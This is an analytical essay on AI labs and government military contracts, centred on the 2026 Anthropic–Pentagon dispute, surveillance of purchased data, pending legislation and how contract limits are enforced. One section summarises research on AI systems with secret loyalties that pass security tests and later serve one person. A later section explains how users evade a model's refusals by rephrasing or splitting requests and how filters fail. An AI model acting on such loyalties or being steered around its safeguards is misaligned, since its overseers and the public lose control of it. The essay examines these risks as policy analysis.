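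People who favour distance see gradual concession in this history. A lab compares each new request with its current policy rather than its original one, so the policy can change a lot without any single decision feeling large. The history fits that description, but dependence on government doesn't explain it very well. OpenAI dropped its ban 17 months before the Pentagon contract. Google had some military business before it deleted its pledge, through a cloud contract it shared with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon placed over $3.9 billion of orders under that contract in three years, but even the whole amount would be modest for a company of Google's size. Both labs may have hoped for more government money, but a lab can hope for that whether or not it already works closely with government.

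Other labs loosened their rules at around the same time. Anthropic announced its exceptions for intelligence agencies in June 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to defence agencies and contractors that November. The companies had very different finances and different relations with Washington, yet they all made these changes in little more than a year. A shared cause seems more likely than four separate cases of dependence.

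Rivalry with China is one possible cause, but it is hard to assess because it is also a convenient argument for companies. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed reported that companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make America lose an AI arms race, and Birhane and colleagues found "National Interest" among the three most common justifications in the articles they studied. The rivalry could be a sincere reason to sell the military better AI, perhaps even for weapons, but it is a much weaker reason to drop a limit on mass surveillance of Americans, one of the two limits in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

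Commercial competition probably explains more of labs' dropped promises than government pressure does. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) argues that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient, and its example is OpenAI's move into advertising. In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI, and in January 2026 the company announced personalised ads. (Abiri says OpenAI insisted that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, which is stronger than Altman's words.) OpenAI also retreated from its founding promise to encourage publication before it lifted its ban on military use. It withheld part of GPT-2 in 2019 and disclosed nothing about GPT-4's architecture in 2023.

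Some labs also stayed away from military work for reasons other than principle. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), which draws on surveys and interviews with business leaders, found that the way the Pentagon writes its contracts was a significant consideration. Easier paperwork might have been enough to persuade such companies to take the work.

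Dependence may matter more later, once a lab has customers, cleared staff and a sales target that make it hard to tighten its rules again. Anthropic's history is mixed evidence for this. It gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon while it was a supplier, which looks like gradual concession, but then kept the last two at great expense. So a lab can still stop making concessions, at least when it earns as little from the government as Anthropic did.

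### When officials need fewer people

The case for distance also rests on what a government could do with very capable AI. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace them with systems that obey only him.

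They describe three ways this could help someone seize power. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty, which pass security tests and later act for that person. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

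The argument depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, far beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025. The first two routes also require governments and armies to put such systems into important positions. But Davidson and colleagues think preparation has to start early, because the capabilities could arrive quickly and good rules take time to write.

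Davidson and colleagues want governments to oversee AI labs more closely, while the labs put limits on what governments may do. They worry about the heads of labs as much as about presidents and generals, and they consider lab leaders the greatest risk when it comes to secret loyalties. A lab without government oversight could therefore also be dangerous.

They ask several things of labs:

- write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how a model should behave, and into the terms of government contracts;
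- train models to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone get around a lab's security or insert a secret loyalty;
- let independent groups test whether models keep to these rules, and audit the models for hidden loyalties;
- protect models against tampering, including by the lab's own senior executives;
- share information about what the models can do, and give several independent parties access to them, so that no small group has the best AI to itself.

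Anthropic has done something close to the first of these. In January 2026 it published a "constitution", a document meant to shape Claude's values, in which it tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Abiri notes that the document covers only the company's general models. Anthropic told *Time* magazine that models for the American military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri takes this to mean that the protection doesn't apply to those models at all, which goes a little further than what Anthropic said. Still, the military is the customer for which Davidson and colleagues most want such a rule.

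A government can also get around contract terms by switching suppliers. Davidson and colleagues hoped the terms would last because a government cannot change them on its own. That was formally true in February 2026, when the Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic sign. But the Pentagon excluded the company and signed with OpenAI the same day.

Two of the safeguards also conflict. Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several labs, so that one lab's secret loyalty can't spread through every system. That is sensible, but a government with several suppliers can more easily drop a lab that objects on principle, which weakens that lab's position.

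### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond to an organisation that is going wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints work better when the people in charge believe the person complaining might leave. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but wouldn't resign over it. Their superiors came to expect their objections and could safely discount them.

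A lab inside a government programme could end up in the same position. Its objections carry weight if officials believe it would give up the contract and if they would miss its product. They are less likely to believe it would leave if it depends on the contract, and they would miss its product less if rivals could readily replace it. People who favour an arm's-length relationship therefore insist on published terms that the lab is ready to walk away over, so that the government knows in advance which objections the lab means seriously.

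Anthropic's experience shows that even a credible threat may fail. The company was willing to lose the contract, and Claude was hard to replace, but the Pentagon didn't give way. Amodei's promise to help the Pentagon move to another supplier was probably the responsible thing to do when people's lives depended on the software, but it made the threat easier to ignore.

Hirschman's theory also supports staying. If leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Similarly, if the most careful labs leave government work, officials will deal only with the less careful ones. This adds to the replacement argument, because the government loses the departing lab's objections as well as its product.

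A lab that keeps its distance also loses information. A company with cleared staff and regular meetings can learn where its model fails and what officials plan to do with it next. A lab without that access has to guess, and may write rules that don't fit the work. Regulators lose information too. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as desirable because regulators need the expertise.

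This is a good argument for regular contact, but closeness may provide less information than its supporters suppose. Anthropic was about as deeply integrated into the Pentagon's systems as any lab, and it still couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. A lab that stays in a programme to get information should therefore ask for it in the contract. Labs and officials can also learn from each other through joint testing, without a sale, so a lab can refuse a contract and keep talking to the government.

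### Safeguards for independence

A lab could limit its dependence by capping the share of its revenue that comes from governments. The cap would have to include sales through partners such as Palantir and Amazon, or the lab could easily avoid it. It would do little at first. Dubach puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in February 2026 at about $14 billion, so a 10% cap would have allowed $1.4 billion a year, seven times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A cap is still worth adopting early, while it costs nothing, because a lab that has come to rely on the money will find reasons to raise it. But it can't protect a lab from losing the government's favour, which hurt Anthropic far more than losing the contract did.

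Separating the sales team from the people who decide what customers may do would address the more ordinary pressures. Someone with a defence revenue target should not also rule on whether a new military use fits the policy. This separation could slow the gradual concessions a lab makes through many small decisions. It would matter less in a crisis, because both teams report to the same chief executive, who may handle the matter personally, as Amodei did in negotiating with the Pentagon. The lab would need a board or outside body with the power to block the chief executive from changing its red lines, and the members of that body should have no stake in government sales.

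Other proposals would strengthen government and civil society. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in both, independent funding for research, and stricter ethics and transparency rules. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules on contact between officials and companies, an idea borrowed from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Expertise seems the most valuable of these, because officials who can check a lab's claims have less need to defer to it. Rules on contact could do harm if they made it difficult for a lab to warn the government about a dangerous model. None of these proposals would stop a government from pressuring a lab.

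Publishing the contracts between labs and governments would help guard against either side capturing the other. Outsiders could see what each had asked for and how the terms changed. If Anthropic's contract terms had been public, journalists and employees could have noticed, without waiting for a lawsuit, that the company allowed its military partners more than its public page suggested.

A lab could make it a condition of sale that it can publish the permitted and forbidden uses. A government will not let a lab publish everything, and some secrecy about military operations is reasonable, but the uses can usually be listed without operational details. Publication alone won't make a lab keep its word, since Google deleted its pledge after it had been public for almost seven years. A lab could also promise to announce any change some months before it takes effect, which would at least give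 staff, customers and legislators time to object.

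## Who should set the limits, governments or companies

Publishing a contract lets outsiders see what limits a lab has placed on a government, but they may still think a company had no right to set them. The Pentagon made that objection to Anthropic in February 2026. It raises the question of who can legitimately decide what an army or a security service may do with a model.

### The argument from democratic authority

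Voters can remove a president, Congress can question his officials and cut their budgets, and courts can overrule them. The public can do none of this to a lab's chief executive, who answers to a board and investors. So when a lab forbids a military use, it takes a public decision away from officials the public can hold to account.

When Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, he accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a statement reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose, so in principle Congress and the courts would still limit his department. According to Townhall (2026), a senior defence official gave Reuters a more practical reason, that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions".

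Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, made a more careful argument when he asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argued that even a term as innocuous as a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that insists on the term gets some say in those decisions, which look like government policy. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) sets out this argument before replying to it.

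His argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two limits were good. Another supplier might forbid using its model to defend a particular ally. People who admire Amodei's red lines probably wouldn't want the next chief executive's views on Taiwan to determine what American forces can do.

Sam Altman argued much the same from inside a lab. He spent the weekend after the break answering questions on X about OpenAI's new Pentagon contract (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). In one answer, he denied that "unelected leaders of private companies" should have as much power as an elected government (Slashdot, *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*). Semafor quoted a post in which he wrote that the prospect of AI companies behaving as if they outranked the government "terrified" him. That week he told employees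 that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, according to a source in Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026).

The principle suited Altman because he had just won the contract. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations* argues that in practice he was deferring to Donald Trump, to whom OpenAI executives have given millions, and that he would never defer to a Democratic president in the same way. The second claim is guesswork, but a lab that defers to elected government on principle must also defer to governments it dislikes. Altman has also said he still mostly trusts the government, according to TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’*, but an argument from democratic authority shouldn't depend on that trust.

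Altman pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", and Zvi reports that he claimed to be ready to "pull the plug" if the department went too far. So Altman and Amodei disagree less than their speeches suggest. Both would refuse some things that officials might consider lawful, but Altman is more willing to trust officials up to that point.

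Grogan (2026), who is not a party to the dispute, defends state control in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. He argues that governments end up controlling any civilian technology that also changes the balance of military power, and that AI is no exception. In his view, a state can't let such a capability depend on a supplier's usage policy or finances. He wants governments to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because no supplier can withdraw them.

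This better explains why governments will want control than why they are entitled to it. Grogan's remedy also weakens the case for what the Pentagon did, because a government that can run its own model has no need to force a lab to sell it one. Schneier's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models by March 2026. But the Pentagon turned mainly to ChatGPT and Grok to replace Claude, so open models may not yet be adequate for its most demanding work.

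### Refusing to sell

Wiblin hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and has long called for more government oversight of AI. He thinks Luckey's question conflates two demands. In his view, democracy requires elected leaders to make decisions about national security, but it does not require private citizens to supply their labour and products for any purpose, on terms set entirely by the government. He associates the second demand with states such as China and North Korea.

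Bruce Schneier, a security expert, reaches a similar conclusion in an essay written with Nathan Sanders, though he thinks less of Anthropic. He calls Amodei's stand "primarily posturing", which may well be worth more to the company than the contracts it lost. He thinks the Pentagon can reasonably insist on products that suit its work, since tanks and hand grenades don't come with ethical guardrails. He believes that the two sides should part if they can't agree, and that only the Pentagon's threats were inappropriate.

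One reader commented on the essay that nobody spends public money in a free market, because a public body has a duty of care to the people who fund it. That is a good objection, but it applies to both things the Pentagon did. The duty is a reason to turn down a product whose limits would hamper the military, and also a reason not to use public purchasing power to punish a company for its opinions.

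Refusing to sell becomes more like governing when a supplier is hard to replace. Claude was for a time the only model on the military's classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal could have blocked some uses for months, and Hegseth's word "veto" had some basis then. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits, and Wiblin says its contract didn't let it cut the military off suddenly. He adds that the government has since accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI.

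Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use as to favour leaving the decision entirely to the military. The poll suggests that many voters don't see such limits as an attack on democracy. But it doesn't give any particular company a mandate to set them, and people's answers to a general question may change once a real operation is at stake.

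Dean Ball's criticism carries some weight because, according to the Hoover Institution, he was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In his March 2026 essay *Clawed*, Ball treats the dispute as a sign of the American republic's decline. In a separate remark that Zvi quotes, he warns against equating "democratic" control of AI with government control. He thinks the gap between the two has never been wider.

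Ball's distinction is a reason to doubt officials who claim to speak for the people, but it doesn't justify letting a chief executive speak for them instead. A lab's right to refuse has to rest on the more modest claim that it controls its own work. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), Ball himself proposed that governments supervise labs as they supervise banks, with rules for the whole company instead of each product. In an emergency, he would use the Defense Production Act to give the government priority access to computing power, without seizing any company.

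Other critics thought Anthropic was naive. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons seriously and argued that no government would tolerate a private company with that much power. He concluded that Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or expect the state to try to destroy it. Wiblin replies that a government's behaviour can be predictable and still be wrong. He also doubts that fear of private power explains what happened, because a government with that fear would have made rules for the whole industry. The Pentagon instead punished Anthropic and did business with its rivals.

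Wiblin has the stronger argument, though Thompson's prediction was partly right, since the government did try to punish Anthropic severely. A court has since ruled the exclusion unlawful, so the company's choices weren't quite as limited as Thompson supposed.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused Anthropic's defenders of hypocrisy, saying that everyone who once favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin replied that people can support a government power and still object to how officials use it. Someone who wants a fire chief to be able to close streets for safety needn't accept a chief who closes them to collect bribes.

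Wiblin admits that the process people prefer can produce a result they oppose. A supporter of regulation who rejects a government's decision ought to have a better reason than disliking it. Wiblin and others have one in this case, because they had asked for government oversight and safety standards, while the Pentagon was demanding that a lab drop restrictions on how the government could use its model.

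### Buying data about citizens

The argument for government authority is most convincing when someone independent can check what officials do. A term such as "all lawful purposes" makes that harder, because the department's own lawyers will usually decide first what is lawful. If a programme is secret, the people it affects won't know to sue.

The clearest example is commercial data, which the Pentagon and Anthropic were also arguing about at the end. The journalist Ross Andersen reported that on the last afternoon, Anthropic learned the Pentagon still wanted to analyse bulk data collected from Americans. This could include people's chatbot questions, search histories, movements and card payments, all checked against one another. Anthropic refused, though according to the New York Times, Amodei had offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs some intelligence-gathering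 inside the United States, as long as nobody used Claude for mass surveillance of commercially acquired data.

Zvi, who openly sides with Anthropic, collected both accounts. Emil Michael said that the Pentagon doesn't spy on Americans' domestic communications, "including via commercial collection", and that doing so would be illegal. Zvi disputes that mass surveillance with AI is illegal in itself. Michael's denial also covers only communications, which may not include records of where someone's phone went or what they bought.

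Suppose a defence agency buys a year of location records and card payments for ten million Americans. Officials normally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over that much of a person's location history, but the law is unsettled on whether they need one to buy similar data from a broker. Before capable models, the labour needed to read the files protected most of these people. An analyst spending an hour on each file would need about 5,000 working years to finish. A model could summarise every person's habits, friends and probable politics from the same data in a tiny fraction of that time.

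The summaries may also be wrong. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* warns that models can misread context, particularly in languages other than English, which can lead agencies to treat harmless people as threats. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* argues that the two sides were fighting over this sort of office work rather than a robot army.

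Someone who favours government authority would say that brokers sell this data openly and Congress could ban agencies from buying it. If companies can use the records to sell shoes, officials should be able to use them to find a foreign agent. On this view, a lab that refuses to help is imposing a privacy rule that Congress has not passed. The lab must also decide how many people can be checked before surveillance counts as "mass". Few people would object to checking 500 suspects, while checking ten million people would draw many objections, but a lab has no special authority to set the limit between the two. This is a good argument, and it is the same one Luckey makes about civilians.

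A supporter of the lab's right to refuse would reply that Congress never really approved this use. When lawmakers did not restrict the purchase of data, nobody could have read ten million files, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they would accept now. The lab may also be one of the few outsiders who hear of the plan before it starts. And if the department truly believes such surveillance is unlawful, it should give up very little by accepting a clause against it. The Pentagon could answer that any such clause would still let a supplier dispute how officials interpret it.

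The lab has the stronger case here. The usual checks on officials work badly when people don't know they are under surveillance, and if the lab refuses, the agency can still ask Congress for clear permission. But a refusal is poor protection, because the agency could take the same files to another lab or run an open model that no company controls.

### Leaving the limits to Congress

Schneier concludes that if the public finds a military use unacceptable, it needs a law against that use. He thinks it is a mistake to rely on either the Pentagon or a company to act in the public interest. He also wants stronger legal protection for companies in government procurement, so that officials can't force them to compromise on safety.

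A law would address several of the problems above. Elected representatives would make it, which would answer Luckey's complaint. It would also bind every supplier and cover the government's own use of open models. That would weaken the replacement argument, because a rival couldn't lawfully supply what Congress had banned. A lab could still refuse more than the law required, but its decision would matter less.

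Another of Schneier's readers asked what happens when America's adversaries don't obey the same law. This is a serious worry for weapons, where a slower system could lose a battle, but much less of one for surveillance at home, since an enemy gains little if the Pentagon leaves Americans' shopping records alone. A harder problem is that officials would interpret the new law too, often in secret. A ban might change little unless Congress also required records, inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

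Democrats introduced several bills in 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would ban three military uses of AI outright, including the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that people should keep making some command decisions however good AI becomes. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced in June, would stop the Defense Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct domestic surveillance of Americans, and ban most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

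Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act takes a more procedural approach. The bill, described in Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*, would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does. It would also require the military to keep detailed records of how it chose targets, give whistleblowers some protection, and prohibit AI in certain cases of mass surveillance.

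These bills had little chance of passing on their own in a Republican Congress. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, was a better route because Congress almost always passes it in some form. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that most of the language came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) explain in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the committee also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

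The Senate draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the military keep records of how targets were selected. A new repository would record failures and near misses.

Despite these rules, the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would apparently allow weapons that Anthropic refused to support, provided they met the conditions. Much would depend on testing, but the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would do it.

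The Senate draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, so it might do little about an agency that buys ten million people's records. A rule that covers only the Pentagon would also leave the police and other civilian agencies free to do the same analysis.

The House draft mostly tells the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and to consider many of the same issues. That directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that nobody has defined the phrase and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. On 5 June, the day the House committee approved its draft, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

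Neither draft would address all of critics' concerns. Just Security points out that autonomous weapons are only one of the military uses of AI that can affect civilians. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the military had used AI heavily to plan strikes on Iran. He said that planners now ask it which targets to attack and with what, and that Congress seemed to want rules for that work too.

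### What had become law by December 2026

By the start of December, Congress had enacted none of these limits. The House passed its NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* was still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to put strong limits into the final version, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

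The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating the defence bill after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with the defence budget, on which the two chambers also disagreed. Judging by *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent technology dispute in the bill by then was over chip sales to China. The negotiators could therefore cut back the rules on military AI without much public notice, though they could just as easily keep them.

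The previous year's NDAA did become law, but its AI provisions are mainly about management. Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how their AI performs, including whether it is lawful. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes another section, which sets up a committee of senior defence officials to study advanced AI. An agency could follow section 6602 and still analyse purchased data on millions of people, if its lawyers considered that legal.

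Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' oversight plans include federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. Hearings could at least establish whether the Pentagon buys such data and what it does with it, which neither side's public statements have settled. Legislation will be harder because Trump can veto it, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new AI laws as uncertain. Until Congress acts, any limit on military AI beyond existing law and the Pentagon's own policies has to come from the contracts that labs sign.

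## How contract limits on military and surveillance use work

A contract term can restrain a government only if someone notices when officials break it and can respond. A lab often has difficulty doing either on a classified network, so labs have combined written terms with software controls and on-site staff. Anthropic and OpenAI claimed to protect nearly the same red lines at the Pentagon, but they relied on these methods to very different degrees.

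### How the government buys AI

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. She disagrees with critics who treated Anthropic's restrictions as an extraordinary demand. How far contractors can go, she adds, depends partly on how the government buys.

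When an agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software, the contract starts from the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy. If the agency wants broader rights, it needs the supplier's consent and often has to pay extra. An agency that orders under a General Services Administration (GSA) master contract generally has to accept the limits GSA agreed to.

The Pentagon's 2025 awards to four labs were instead "other transaction" agreements. These are exempt from the main federal procurement rules, so the lab and the Pentagon negotiate the terms. A lab can push for restrictions, but the Pentagon can demand that there be none.

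In January 2026, Hegseth made that demand general by instructing the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). His memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording can reasonably be read to cover technical controls as well as contract terms. If so, the department doesn't want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's policy.

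### Detecting a breach on a classified network

A usage policy is the simplest kind of limit and probably the hardest to enforce in secret work. The lab writes it for customers in general, and it binds a government only if the contract includes it. Because Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, it would have had to learn of a breach from officials, a partner such as Palantir, or the press. It could then have complained or threatened to end the contract.

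A lab can negotiate exceptions that relax its policy for a particular customer, as Anthropic did for intelligence agencies in 2024. These exceptions can make a breach harder to recognise, because once an agency may analyse foreign intelligence, the same request can be allowed or forbidden depending on whose data it involves. Anthropic sensibly preferred agencies that would keep talking to it, since it had few other ways to learn about misuse.

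A clause in a negotiated contract gives the lab a firmer legal claim, but it doesn't help the lab discover a breach, and remedies tend to come late. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier in a dispute typically has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards. Under an "other transaction" agreement, that procedure applies only if the parties included it in the agreement. When the military gets a model through another company's product, as it did with Claude through Palantir's, the lab's rights may depend on its agreement with that company.

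The lab could also terminate the contract, but by then officials would already have done what the lab objected to, and they might not let it leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become very dependent on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

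A developer can also train a model to refuse forbidden requests. This works even where the lab can't see how the model is being used, and it can prevent a forbidden use instead of punishing it later. But the lab may never hear about the refusal, and a determined user can rephrase the request or break it into innocent-looking parts. The model may also have only the information the user supplies. If an analyst pastes in a year of location records and labels the people "foreign suspects", the model may have no way to check whether the label is accurate.

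It is unclear how much Anthropic relied on training Claude to refuse prohibited uses at the Pentagon. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that the company's two limits were in its contract terms and in safeguards built into Claude. But the court in Anthropic's case found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its policy. Both accounts could be right if the training made some misuse harder without preventing it. Claude's published constitution doesn't resolve this because it covers only Anthropic's general models.

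Filters, which labs call classifiers, are separate programs that scan requests and answers and can block them. A lab that runs its own filters can stop a forbidden use immediately and may get a record of the attempt, though on a classified network only people with clearances could read it. But filters have trouble judging purpose. A request to summarise location data looks much the same whether the people tracked are foreign agents or American protesters. And if a customer runs the model on its own hardware, the lab may lose all control of the filters.

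Cleared staff can make up for some of this. An engineer who works alongside analysts can ask what the data is for. But an engineer who sees a breach can't describe classified work to journalists, and may not be free to discuss it with most colleagues at the lab. The engineer's job may also depend on good relations with the customer. At best, the lab finds out early enough to object in private or tighten its filters.

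### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms compared

By late February 2026, Anthropic was willing to accept broad military use of Claude, except for what Amodei called "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". He described the latter as weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

The Pentagon sent Anthropic new wording shortly before the deadline. Anthropic responded that the wording "made virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). OpenAI then accepted "all lawful purposes" in a contract that also cites specific laws and policies. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added two clauses on surveillance on 2 March.

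| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Broad military use, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons, because current AI is too unreliable | No independent control of such weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
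| Other automated decisions | Not one of the two exceptions | No high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a person |
| Domestic policing | Not one of the two exceptions | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing, and other laws permit |
| Intelligence work | Supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement |
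| Technical controls | Some safeguards in the model, according to Fortune | Cloud-only use, filters run by OpenAI, and cleared staff |

OpenAI's first wording on surveillance was weak because it ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring with some constraints. Officials could also have argued that records sold on the open market aren't private. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, said in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that no law stops agencies from buying such records in bulk and having AI analyse them.

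The new clauses explicitly covered purchased data. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, conceded that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered" and said the update addressed them. He added that the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

In one respect, the amended clause is broader than Anthropic's red line. It doesn't contain the word "mass", so on its face it covers deliberate surveillance of a single American. The Pentagon's behaviour is puzzling because it reportedly refused on a Friday to give up analysing Americans' bulk data, yet by Monday it had signed a clause that appears to forbid such analysis.

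Tillipman plausibly suggests that the Pentagon cared most about who would interpret the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted prohibitions that it could enforce itself, even against uses the government considered lawful. OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets. She thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling the model during an operation.

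The amended clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", a phrase that could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. Tillipman leans towards the second reading. If she is right, the clause adds little to existing law, except that OpenAI could treat illegal surveillance as a breach of contract. That would still be useful, because a company usually can't sue over other people's constitutional rights.

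The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's wording leaves a larger gap. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find everyone who visited a building that foreign agents use. The purchased records cover 40,000 phones, most of which belong to Americans. The analyst is looking for foreigners, but the model also traces the Americans' movements. Under Anthropic's wording, the two sides would argue over whether tracking 40,000 people is "mass" surveillance, while under OpenAI's they would argue over whether anyone intended to track the Americans.

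This reading is plausible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that the government has for years described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental to collecting foreign communications. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or adding procedures for handling them. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI’s deal with the Department of Defense* asked OpenAI to explain what counts as mass domestic surveillance and which forms the company thinks are legal.

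The exclusion of intelligence agencies may matter more than either clause, because those agencies do much of the work that people worry about. But the two clauses OpenAI published don't mention the exclusion, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes it to a post by Altman on X saying that the Pentagon had "affirmed" it. The Pentagon and OpenAI could also end the exclusion by signing the new agreement it calls for.

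Anthropic's wording on weapons is firmer than OpenAI's. OpenAI's clause applies only where a law, regulation or policy requires human control, so it would forbid nothing if the Pentagon dropped that requirement. Anthropic's limit didn't depend on the law, although Amodei never presented it as permanent. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he said he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable but it did not accept.

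OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model running on the device and OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less convincing for a system in which a model in a data centre selects targets and sends them to a weapon that attacks them. Preventing that use would depend on the filters and on what "independently direct" means in the contract.

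### Whether the contract froze the law

OpenAI claims that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that its models would still have to meet those standards if the government later relaxed them. If so, the agreement goes well beyond a promise to obey the law. OpenAI's head of national security has said the company intended this, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. But that intention may matter little unless the Pentagon shared it.

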